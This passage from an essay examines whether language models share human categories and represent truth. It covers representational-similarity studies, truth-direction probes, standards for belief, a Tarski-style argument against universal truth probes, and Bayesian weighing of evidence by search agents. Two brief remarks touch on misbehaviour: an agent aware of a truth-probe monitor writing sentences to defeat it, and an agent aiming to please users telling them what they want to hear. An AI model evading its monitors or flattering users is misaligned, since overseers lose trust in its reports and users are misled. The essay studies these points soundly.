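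This is a serious criticism of the claim that the network learned nothing about gravity, but a weaker one of the claim that the network did not apply what it had learned. A probe finds information that a researcher already knows to look for, while the original experiment tested what the network does with a new problem. An agent that represents the inverse-square pattern but loses it as soon as it starts learning a related task has a poor basis for inquiry in practice.

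Neither reply helps premise 4 much. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the network learned either a theory of curves or a theory of forces from the same kind of data about the same planet, depending on how much of the past it could use. The objects in its ontology were the same in both cases.

### Alignment on problems that models get wrong

The orbit experiments used small networks trained on a single subject. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models that represent a problem similarly also reason about it similarly. They gave 800 problems to 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The problems covered school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and how everyday events are likely to continue, with 200 on each.

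For each problem, they recorded each model's vectors at the prompt's last token in every layer. They compared models mainly by CKA, the measure of overall arrangement, and averaged the results over all 91 pairs from a subset of 14 models. They called a problem hard if at most four of these 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did.

| Higher average CKA | | Lower average CKA | |
|---|---|---|---|
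| Hard problems | 0.897 | Easy problems | 0.830 |
| Both models wrong | 0.959 | Both models right | 0.897 |
| Different answers | 0.951 | Same answer | 0.906 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 | Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 | Trained models | 0.612 |

The central finding is that models were more alike on the problems most of them failed than on the easy ones. Adding the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, hardly changed the gap. Neighbour scores were also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584).

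The gap in CKA varied by subject, however. It was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for everyday events. In mathematics it was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work similarly, but acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. The general claim that "alignment is strongest where reasoning fails" is therefore supported by only two of the four subjects.

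The paper also proposes that when a model mixes all the words in a prompt in roughly equal proportions, its own peculiarities have less influence on the result. In six models, attention was spread more evenly over the prompt when fewer models could solve the problem. This correlation is moderate, about 0.4 in size, and the paper does not test the proposed mechanism by changing the attention.

The comparison of layers is harder to interpret. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They attribute the low similarity after that point to differences in how models produce outputs, and conclude that models share their perception of a problem but not their reasoning. But all the vectors come from the end of the prompt, before a model has written anything. The late layers at that position prepare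 the first token of the answer, and models may differ there because they have different vocabularies or usually start replies differently. On a multi-step mathematics problem, much of the reasoning happens in the text a model writes afterwards, which these measurements do not cover.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information about their own correctness. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from a model's vectors changed 1.5% of its answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. They conclude that models encode the information without using it. But the probe's advantage was only three points, so it may have found very little to remove.

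The objection to premise 4 requires only that models can place problems in very similar arrangements and still give different answers, or the same wrong ones. This is a weaker claim than the one Usama and Chang make, and their results support it reasonably well, even if the exact order of the scores is uncertain.

### What the untrained networks show

Surprisingly, the study found that networks with random weights were more alike than trained models. Their average CKA was 0.864, against 0.612 for trained models, and their neighbour scores were 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike. They attribute the remaining similarity to shared design and shared data statistics, and do not consider it evidence that models converge on a common model of reality.

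Two pairs of networks can be similar for different reasons. Take the questions "How far is Mars from the Sun?", "How far is Rome from the sea?" and "Which planet has the longest year?" An untrained transformer mixes word vectors in a fixed but arbitrary way, so it tends to group the first two questions, which share most of their words. A trained one might group the first and last, because both are about planets. Two untrained networks would then be similar because they both group questions by wording, and two trained ones because they both group them by subject. If the untrained pair scored 0.864 for similarity and the trained pair 0.612, the lower score would not measure how much of the original similarity was left after training.

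A better test of the "residue" claim would compare each trained model with an untrained copy of itself. If the shared arrangement came from the design, the two should match well. In their baselines, Usama and Chang compare untrained models only with other untrained models, and trained models only with other trained ones.

Some of the high CKA may also come from the width effect that Gröger and colleagues identified. For two sets of pure noise with d coordinates each and n items, CKA comes out at about

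d / (d + n).

With 3,000 coordinates, pure noise would score 0.79 for 800 items and 0.94 for 200. The vectors of real models are far from pure noise, so the bias should be smaller, but it still makes a score of 0.864 much less impressive. It also makes scores for about 200 hard or easy problems not comparable with scores for all 800. Chance cannot explain the neighbour scores this way, since unrelated models would share fewer than one in a hundred neighbours. The untrained networks' representations did have something in common, and shared wording is a likely reason.

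The study's own figures create a further difficulty. The average CKA for middle layers is 0.944 in trained models, higher than the 0.864 in untrained ones. The figure is 0.917 for deep layers but only 0.274 for layers after the "decision". Usama and Chang do not reconcile these numbers with the overall average of 0.612. Perhaps that average includes the late layers, where models prepare different outputs. If so, training could make models more alike in the middle and less alike at the end, rather than driving them apart throughout.

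*The Platonic Defense* (2026) found the opposite in encoders that learned without labels. Trained models aligned 30 to 100 times more strongly than untrained ones, which the paper attributes to learning. Training apparently raises or lowers similarity depending on the networks, the inputs and the measure.

The baseline therefore gives weak support to Usama and Chang's conclusion about trained models, but good support to the charge that the standard is too easy to meet. Networks that have learned nothing can reach 0.864, and unlike a dictionary, they don't depend on compilers who knew what the words meant. So a high score of this kind cannot be a mark of intelligence, or even of having an ontology.

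### Intelligence with other categories

The evidence so far concerns what a shared ontology leaves out, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) can be used to argue that intelligence may not require one. The paper defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weigh them against each other, so the paper rejects the idea of a single scale for ranking people, animals and machines.

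They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours and strange to the degree that it does not. A system can be outwardly familiar but inwardly strange if it behaves as we do but produces that behavior by different means. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman ability at some tasks and odd mistakes at others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of an image classifier that labels ordinary pictures correctly but mislabels pictures that have been changed in ways people cannot see. Critics have taken such errors to prove that the classifier has no real grasp of its categories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, which suggest that the classifier is responding consistently to image features invisible to people. It applies our word "dog" to a slightly different set of pictures than we do.

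Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not discuss ontology, so this argument is a reconstruction from their definition of intelligence, which does not mention our categories. A system that sorted its surroundings entirely by features we cannot perceive could still use information to achieve its goals, and so count as intelligent. Testing it for shared categories would measure how familiar the system is to us rather than how intelligent it is. The test would be unfair in much the same way as a dolphin judging people by their echolocation.

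They also argue that a bizarre failure at one task does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as a high IQ score does not show that it has it. By that reasoning, the objector can count the orbit network's failure to recover Newton's law against its grasp of mechanics, but against very little else.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result that puts some limits on how different the categories of successful inquirers could be. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about what they can observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's variable is.

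Take two separate portions of a gas that is at the same temperature throughout. Alice's hidden variable is the temperature, and it has two properties:

- Mediation: once the temperature is known, the details of one portion carry no further information about the details of the other.
- Redundancy: either portion is enough to determine the temperature.

Bob may have no concept of temperature. But Wentworth and Lorell require mediation of both agents, so his hidden variable must account for everything the two portions have in common. That includes the temperature, because each portion reveals it, so Bob's variable must contain enough information to calculate it. For instance, the variable might be a record of how every molecule in the first portion is moving.

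Wentworth and Lorell show that, under their assumptions, these are the only variables for which Alice has such a guarantee, and that approximate versions of the result also hold. Bob's categories still need not match Alice's, and the calculation that connects them could be long. The result rules out only that Bob predicts as well as Alice while lacking the information behind categories of this kind.

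The assumption that both agents already make the same predictions is demanding. Tycho and Kepler differed about where Mars would appear, and inquirers generally have more to learn because their predictions are imperfect. The theorem also gives no guarantee for categories that fail either condition. It supports the idea that intelligent beings in the same environment will have some translatable concepts, but it does not establish how many.

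### A precondition and not a test

A defender of premise 4 can adopt its weaker reading, which makes a shared ontology a precondition for intelligence rather than a test of it. Unintelligent systems can then meet the condition without refuting the premise, just as a typewriter can have an alphabet without refuting the claim that readers need one.

Treating a shared ontology as only a precondition for intelligence is a good answer to the objections that it is too easy to acquire and doesn't address error, but it makes the argument from embeddings less interesting. That argument was interesting partly because it suggested, as Chehreghani hoped, that a large share of the work was already done once a model had been trained. If an ontology is only a precondition, nearly all the work may remain. Kepler knew of the planets and had the data in 1600, but he still needed years of calculation to arrive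 at an ellipse.

The retreat also leaves the defender open to the objection that a strange intelligence might lack the shared ontology, because a precondition has to be necessary. In reply, the defender can draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that disagreement makes sense only against a background of agreement. In one of his examples, a man watches a ketch sail past and says "Look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. The man's companion may decide that he has misjudged the mast's position or that he uses the word "yawl" differently. Either explanation assumes that the two share many beliefs about boats, water and what is in front of them. If they shared none of these beliefs, the companion would have no reason to think he was talking about the boat.

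Tycho and Kepler, for example, could disagree about whether the Earth moves because they agreed about so much else concerning it, such as that it is round and that they were standing on it. Davidson went further and doubted that there could be a way of conceiving the world that we could never translate even in part, since we would have no reason to regard it as a way of conceiving anything. If he was right, any intelligence, however strange, must conceive the world in a way that we could at least partly translate.

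However, Davidson's argument supports premise 4 only awkwardly, because the background he had in mind consists of shared beliefs, most of them true, rather than categories that an agent has before it believes anything. He rejected the separation between a scheme that organises experience and the content it organises. On his view, we cannot first establish that a model has our ontology and then ask what it believes, because we find out which things it is thinking about by finding out what it believes about them.

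He may also have asked for too much agreement. Lucy seems to refer to Peano although her only belief about him is false. A speaker can therefore disagree with others about a thing while sharing hardly any beliefs about it. But she can do so only because she shares many other beliefs with them, such as what mathematicians and proofs are. The example suggests that disagreement requires less shared background than he thought, but still requires some.

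Davidson's argument concerns the conditions for interpreting someone. People need at least a partial translation to check an artificial agent's claims, but it is less clear that the agent needs our categories at all for its own inquiry. A strange intelligence could perhaps discover its own mistakes without our being able to tell what they were.

An agent needs some way of dividing the world into categories before it can frame a hypothesis. If people are to judge its hypotheses, enough of its categories must be translatable into theirs. The agent's categories need not match ours, but they must remain open to change, as the category of planets was when Kepler included the Earth. Even an agent that meets all these conditions may be unable to tell which of its hypotheses are true.

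## From representing things to representing which claims are true

Tycho and Kepler agreed about which bodies exist but disagreed about whether the Earth moves. To take either side, an agent needs not only vectors for things and kinds of things but also something internal that distinguishes the claims it accepts from those it rejects.

Researchers have looked for this difference in language models, usually as a "truth direction", a direction in the space of a model's internal vectors along which true statements lie further than false ones. If a single direction worked for every claim, researchers could use a linear probe to find which claims a model represents as true, even on questions that nobody has settled.

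### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023 the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 true and false statements covering six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data, and the probes usually did well. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and then added "not" to some of the statements.

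Their probes classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing, on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then trained new probes on data that included the affirmative version of every test statement, as well as negated statements about companies. These still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated scientific statements correctly.

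A toy example shows how a probe can do worse than chance. Suppose the first number in each statement's vector records whether the statement is true, and the second records how strongly writers associate the city with the country. The probe's direction is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones. A statement's score is the dot product of its vector with that direction, and a positive score means "true".

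| Statement | Truth | Vector | Score, direction from affirmative statements (2, 4) | Score, direction from all four (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Poland | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Poland | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |

The direction learned from the two affirmative statements mostly measures association, so it gets both negated statements wrong. Training on all four statements cancels the association and leaves a direction that measures truth. But the toy model has a number for truth by construction, and a real model may not.

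Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of statements and their negations, so that the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1 without both being near 0.5. The probes met these conditions but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Probes on the last layer gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

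Better data might fix that error, but many properties other than truth satisfy the same conditions. A probe that tracked the opinions of chemists in 1770 could assign coherent probabilities of 0.9 to "Burning metals release phlogiston" and 0.1 to its negation.

### Computing a direction and intervening on it

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to resolve the dispute with simpler data. Each of their main datasets used one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". Other datasets negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark chose statements whose truth values the models had very probably learned.

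They first looked for where a model stores the relevant information. They gave Llama-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then copied in internal vectors from a run in which the city was Toronto, one position and layer at a time. Copying the vectors at the end of the statement, including the one for the full stop, moved the answer towards "true". Information about the whole statement seemed to collect at those positions.

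From these vectors they computed the direction

θ = μ_true − μ_false,

where each μ is the average vector for statements of that kind, as in the toy example. In the two larger of their three models, probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Scale mattered too. In the 13-billion-parameter model, truth ran in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion-parameter model it ran in the same direction.

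To find out whether the models used the direction, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the vectors of false translations and measured how far the answers moved. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones. If adding θ raises the figure for false statements to 0.56, the effect is

(0.56 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.85.

An effect of 1 would mean that the model treats false statements exactly as it treats true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 in the reverse case, making the model treat true statements as false. Directions fitted to the same data by logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, reached only 0.33 and 0.52. Yet the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally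 well, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what the model uses.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the direction measured only how probable a text is by training probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some of the factual datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be improbable. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country. This is good evidence that the models represent something beyond the probability of text.

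The interventions separate truth from probability less clearly. In the smaller model, shifting statements along the direction for likely text also changed answers, with effects of 0.70 and 0.54, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. They ran the interventions on affirmative translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so pushing a statement towards "probable" may have had much the same effect as pushing it towards "true". They also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief, because their statements are simple and uncontroversial.

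### How far a truth direction generalises

More recent work suggests that negation is a smaller problem than it first appeared. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), that study found strong generalisation across simple logical changes but weaker generalisation to general-knowledge questions.

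Poulis and colleagues asked whether the difficulty of a claim explains the difference. They used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and focused on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

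A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, it scored about 0 between layers 4 and 10 and generalised well only from the middle layers. In layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for one that does not reverse. By layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the direction that does not reverse accounted for more. In the toy example's terms, the early layers contain mostly association and the later ones mostly truth. Researchers who each probe only one layer can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

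Harder claims caused failures that later layers did not repair. The table gives results for layer 25 when the model received only the statement.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Statements about one or two cities | 0.96 |
| How many of five cities are in a country | The same task | 0.82 |
| How many of two cities are in a country | The five-city task | 0.57 |
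| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | below 0.65 |

The first result is impressive, because arithmetic and geography have little in common. The failure on longer sums is harder to interpret. The model may not have worked out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 by the time it reaches the full stop, in which case the probe would have nothing to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, which would have helped to settle this. Lack of ability does not explain the five-city result, though. A probe trained on that task scored 0.82, so the information was present, but mostly along a different direction.

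The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction was nearly at right angles to the one they found without the question. Asking for a judgment sometimes helped probes generalise. The probe for sums with two operations had generalised poorly to simple statements about cities, but with such instructions it scored 0.96 on them. Still, anyone who fitted a probe to one kind of prompt and used it on another could misread the model.

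*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concerns a slightly different kind of direction, which indicates whether a model's own answer is correct. Probes for different factual-recall datasets worked on one another's data but generally failed on other kinds of task. Most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5, which the paper calls nearly orthogonal. This is a loose standard, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The evidence counts against a single direction that works for every task, but the directions for different tasks may still have something in common.

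### When an internal state counts as a belief

Even a direction that separated true claims from false ones in every domain might not show what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to a person whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The person can make excellent predictions by reversing the uncle's forecasts, but the reversed forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own forecasts.

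*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the state should usually be right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. The early probes passed on affirmative statements about science, with over 80% correct. The probes that learned to detect "not" failed.
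- Coherence: the state should respect logic and survive rewording. A state passes if it marks "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as true in either order and marks "Paris is not in France" as false. It fails if it marks both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true.
- Uniformity: the same method should be able to read the state in different subject areas. The direction from number comparisons passed when it also classified Spanish translations. The direction from the two-city task failed on five cities.
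- Use: the model should rely on the state in the way an agent relies on a belief. Marks and Tegmark's direction passed a narrow test when changing it changed the model's answers. The reversed forecasts fail, since the uncle never acts on them.

No condition is enough by itself. Labelled test statements have to be uncontroversial, so accuracy cannot distinguish truth from common belief, and coherence has the same weakness. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model might track truth differently for each subject, which would give it beliefs in some sense but no single representation of belief.

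The accuracy condition would unfairly penalize a model trained only on chemistry from before 1770, which could mark "Burning metals release phlogiston" as true for the same reasons the chemists did. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test and helps explain why a model succeeds. They allow that reasonableness might be the better standard for a model with specially selected training data.

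Chalmers's proposal, propositional interpretability, is to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, which would require more than a truth direction. The main challenge he sets the field is "thought logging", a continuous record of a system's relevant attitudes. For a robot fetching a paper, the log might show that it wants to have the paper, has a credence of 0.9 that the paper is on the table, and supposes for the sake of planning that somebody has moved it.

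A truth probe could supply one kind of entry for this log. It might show whether the model represents the sentence "The paper is on the table" as true. But someone has to choose the sentence first, so we cannot use the probe to find which propositions the model is considering. The probe must also distinguish belief from supposition, such as when the model is continuing a detective novel.

Credences are also hard to record with a probe. Burns and colleagues' method rewards a probe for extreme answers, however uncertain the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a better test, in which the prompt describes a random draw from an urn containing six yellow balls and four purple ones. If the model has a credence that the ball drawn is purple, a good probe should read 0.4.

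### Representation and action

Beliefs also guide what an agent does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether chatbots have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide this into two questions, whether the underlying models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

On representation they are fairly confident. They take five conditions from philosophical theories and argue that language models meet each one to a significant degree:

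- Internal states carry information about the world. Probes on Othello-GPT, the transformer trained on transcripts of a board game, recovered the state of the squares with an error rate of only 1.7%.
- These states affect the output, as the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board showed.
- The model reasons with them in recognisable ways. A small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, first memorised its examples and then developed a general method that solved new ones.
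- Their structure matches what they represent. GPT-3 saw examples of how numbers encode shades of red and could then work out the encoding for shades of blue.
- Training selected them because they reduced errors, much as evolution selects useful traits.

Several of these examples involve games or small artificial tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures, such as incoherent internal maps of cities. They think belief might require a model to mark sentences as true or false and use those marks to decide what to write, and they regard the evidence that models do this as inconclusive.

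The evidence on action is also mixed. Interpretationists in philosophy attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever these best explain its behaviour. Agents that write software fit this description fairly well. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails, so it is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes that a particular file contains the error.

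However, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that an agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and that current agents typically start each session without memories of earlier ones. Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's behaviour considerably. They think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that the model has a mind. If rewording a prompt changes which goal an agent pursues, it is unclear what the agent wanted.

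Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, so that the one playing chess has no interest in the poem another is writing. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the behaviour. The first reply seems weaker for premise 4, because an inquirer needs to keep its conclusions long enough to build on them. They propose testing the second by checking how an agent's strategy in a game changes under different prompts. But pleasing the user is a poor motive for seeking the truth, because it gives the agent a reason to tell people what they want to hear.

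In a second tradition, representationalism, a system has a belief when one of its internal states has the right content and plays the right role in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein think models have a better chance of qualifying as believers on this view, because researchers can inspect and alter every internal state. But a representation that does not guide behaviour consistently across prompts would fail this standard too.

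### A sentence that every probe gets wrong

So far, the problems with truth probes have come from experiments. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that a universal truth probe is impossible in principle. His argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all of its own sentences. It has four steps:

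1. Choose a model, a layer, a probe and a cut-off score. Together they make up a procedure, P, that returns TRUE or FALSE for any English sentence.
2. English can describe P, so English also contains sentences about P's results, such as "P returns TRUE for 'Paris is in France'".
3. One of these sentences is about itself: "P returns FALSE for this sentence."
4. Give that sentence to P. If P returns FALSE, then the sentence is true and P is wrong. If P returns TRUE, then the sentence is false and P is wrong again.

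What Jansma calls a paradox is one only if P is assumed to be always right. A real probe returns one of the two answers, which makes the sentence true or false in the ordinary way, and the probe's answer is wrong. A second probe could classify the same sentence correctly, but it would misclassify a similar sentence about itself.

Allowing degrees of truth helps only with the simplest cases. If the negation of a sentence with truth score x has the score 1 − x, then "This sentence is not true" can consistently have the score 0.5, because 0.5 = 1 − 0.5. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5". If its score were below 0.5, the sentence would be completely true and its score should be 1, while a score of 0.5 or more would make it completely false, so its score should be 0.

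Jansma also built a small probe for the model Qwen3.5-4B from 120 sentences. It classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, but its scores for problematic self-referring sentences were erratic. Self-reference alone was not the cause, because the probe handled "This sentence is written in English" correctly. Jansma describes the experiment as a toy, and the logical argument does not depend on it.

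Tarski's theorem hardly affects probes for ordinary factual claims. It applies to languages that can describe their own truth predicate, and it does not rule out a perfect test of truth for a language that cannot. Sentences in a dataset about cities, such as "Paris is in France", do not mention probes, and for a finite list of cities a table of correct answers would be such a test. The probes that failed on negation and counting did so for reasons unrelated to the theorem, and it does not prevent anyone from fixing those failures.

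Despite its title, the argument also has little to do with directions. It applies equally to a non-linear probe, a panel of experts with a fixed voting rule, or a person. If Anna believes "Anna does not believe this sentence", she believes something false, and if she does not believe it, there is a truth that she does not believe. She can still find out whether it is raining. The practical exception would be a probe monitoring an agent that knows about the probe, since the agent might write sentences about the probe's verdicts. Even then, only a narrow class of sentences would cause problems.

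### Whether predicting text rewards tracking the truth

A more general objection is that nothing would lead a language model to represent truth. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which, so its internal workings cannot be sensitive to truth. On his view, it might contain knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. *Incentives or Ontology?* similarly treats transformers as models of text rather than of the world.

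Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs accurate beliefs about companies. In the same way, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein add that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the text of a physics textbook.

Coin tosses show how prediction can reward tracking something hidden. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 80% of the time. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.65. After one head, the probability that the coin is biased rises to

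(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62,

and the probability of another head rises to 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.68. The best predictor behaves as if it had a credence about the coin, although it only ever receives the words "heads" and "tails".

Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' internal vectors came to encode the probabilities of the hidden states, even when those probabilities formed a complicated pattern. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system trained to predict sequences can represent only the sequences.

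In these cases, however, the data depended reliably on the hidden facts. If somebody reported "heads" after every toss, the best predictor would learn about the reporter and nothing about the coin. Ordinary text contains both kinds of data. Some eighteenth-century chemists who thought that burning metals lose phlogiston also reported that the metals got heavier. A model has to track what happened on the balance to predict the reported weights, and what the chemists believed to predict their explanations. The same training can therefore reward a model for representing facts in one sentence and false beliefs in the next. Andreas's small network similarly learned to represent what different types of author believed.

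The training task therefore implies neither Shanahan's conclusion nor its opposite. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some environments put little pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs, and that evolution can even favour misperception. They consider the question largely empirical. The experiments with likely and unlikely text support them against the view that models represent only the probability of words, but most truth directions may still represent what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Testing this would require claims that most writers get wrong but that a model could judge correctly from other things it has read, such as the weights in the chemists' reports.

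## Search agents and the weighing of evidence

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine before it answers. Like someone trying to learn from eighteenth-century chemists' reports alone whether burning metals lose something, it has to decide how much each source should count. That depends on whether the source is relevant, how strongly it favours one answer, and whether its writer observed anything or just repeated someone else. The agent also has to decide when to stop reading and answer.

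### Combining reports

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how much a report should change a credence. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the report is irrelevant to the claim, and the further it is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 that a factory has closed, or odds of 1 to 4. A local newspaper would report a closure 60% of the time if the factory had closed and, because rumours are common, 20% of the time if it had not. A report therefore multiplies the odds by 3. If two newspapers report the closure independently, the odds become 1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4, a credence of about 0.69. If the second newspaper copied the first, its report adds nothing, and the odds are 3/4, a credence of about 0.43. The agent should therefore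 think the closure more likely than not only if the second report is independent, and it may not be able to tell this from the article.

The absence of a report is also evidence. If a newspaper prints nothing about a closure, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, and the credence falls from 0.2 to 0.11. An agent that reads only pages mentioning a closure will never make this adjustment.

To apply Bayes' rule, an agent must already have hypotheses to divide its credence among and know how likely the evidence is under each. An ontology helps to supply the hypotheses but not the likelihoods, here 60% and 20%, which come from knowing how newspapers behave.

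### When another query is worth making

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that follows Bayes' rule. Let e stand for a possible result of looking and a for an action. The theorem follows from the inequality

Σ_e P(e) max_a EU(a | e) ≥ max_a Σ_e P(e) EU(a | e),

where EU(a | e) is the expected utility of the action given the result. On the left, the agent chooses after seeing the result, and on the right it chooses beforehand. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done without looking.

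For example, a haulage company gains 10 by sending a lorry to a factory if it is open and loses 30 if it is closed. If the company's credence that the factory is closed is 0.2, sending the lorry is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and keeping it at home is worth 0. Suppose the company checks one newspaper first. It has a 28% chance of finding a report of the closure, in which case it keeps the lorry at home. Otherwise its credence falls to about 0.11, and sending the lorry is worth about 5.56. The expected gain with the newspaper is 0.72 × 5.56 ≈ 4, so it is worth paying up to 2 for the newspaper.

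This also gives a rule for stopping. Once one newspaper has reported the closure, checking one more is worth nothing, because the lorry stays at home whatever it prints. If the first newspaper was silent, a second is worth about 0.22. (After one report of the closure, two further silent newspapers would change the decision, so an agent that only ever considers its next query can stop too early.)

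Good's theorem assumes that looking costs nothing and does not alter the facts or the available actions. Its demanding assumption is that the agent is sure it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Suppose an agent reads the copied article, counts it as independent, and accepts an even bet on the closure because its credence is 0.69. The evidence supports a credence of only 0.43, so the agent loses about 14 pence per pound staked on average. If it had read only the first article, it would have declined the bet, so the free second article made it worse off.

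### Correct answers from ungrounded reasoning

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark for how search agents handle evidence on the way to an answer. Three experts annotated 190 traces, which are records of an agent's reasoning, searches, results and final answer, with more than 1,800 steps in all. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the experts at 0.73, and Shao and colleagues then used it to label 28,493 more traces from seven sets of factual questions.

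The labels mark each search result as sufficient or insufficient and as clear or unclear. Evidence is good if it is both sufficient and clear, partial if it is only one of these, and poor if it is neither. SeekBench then measures:

- groundedness, the share of an agent's reasoning steps whose factual claims all have direct support in the retrieved text;
- recovery, how quickly an agent that starts with poor evidence gets to good evidence;
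- calibration, whether the agent answers when it has good evidence and only then.

Calibration here concerns when an agent answers, not how confident it says it is.

Shao and colleagues compared a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with four agents that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. They tested the small model both with and without a few worked examples in its prompt. F1, the answer score in the table, measures the overlap between an agent's answer and the reference answer.

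| Agent | F1 | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.5% | 63% | 3% |
| Base model with examples | 36.0% | 51% | 2% |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0% | 46% | 5% |
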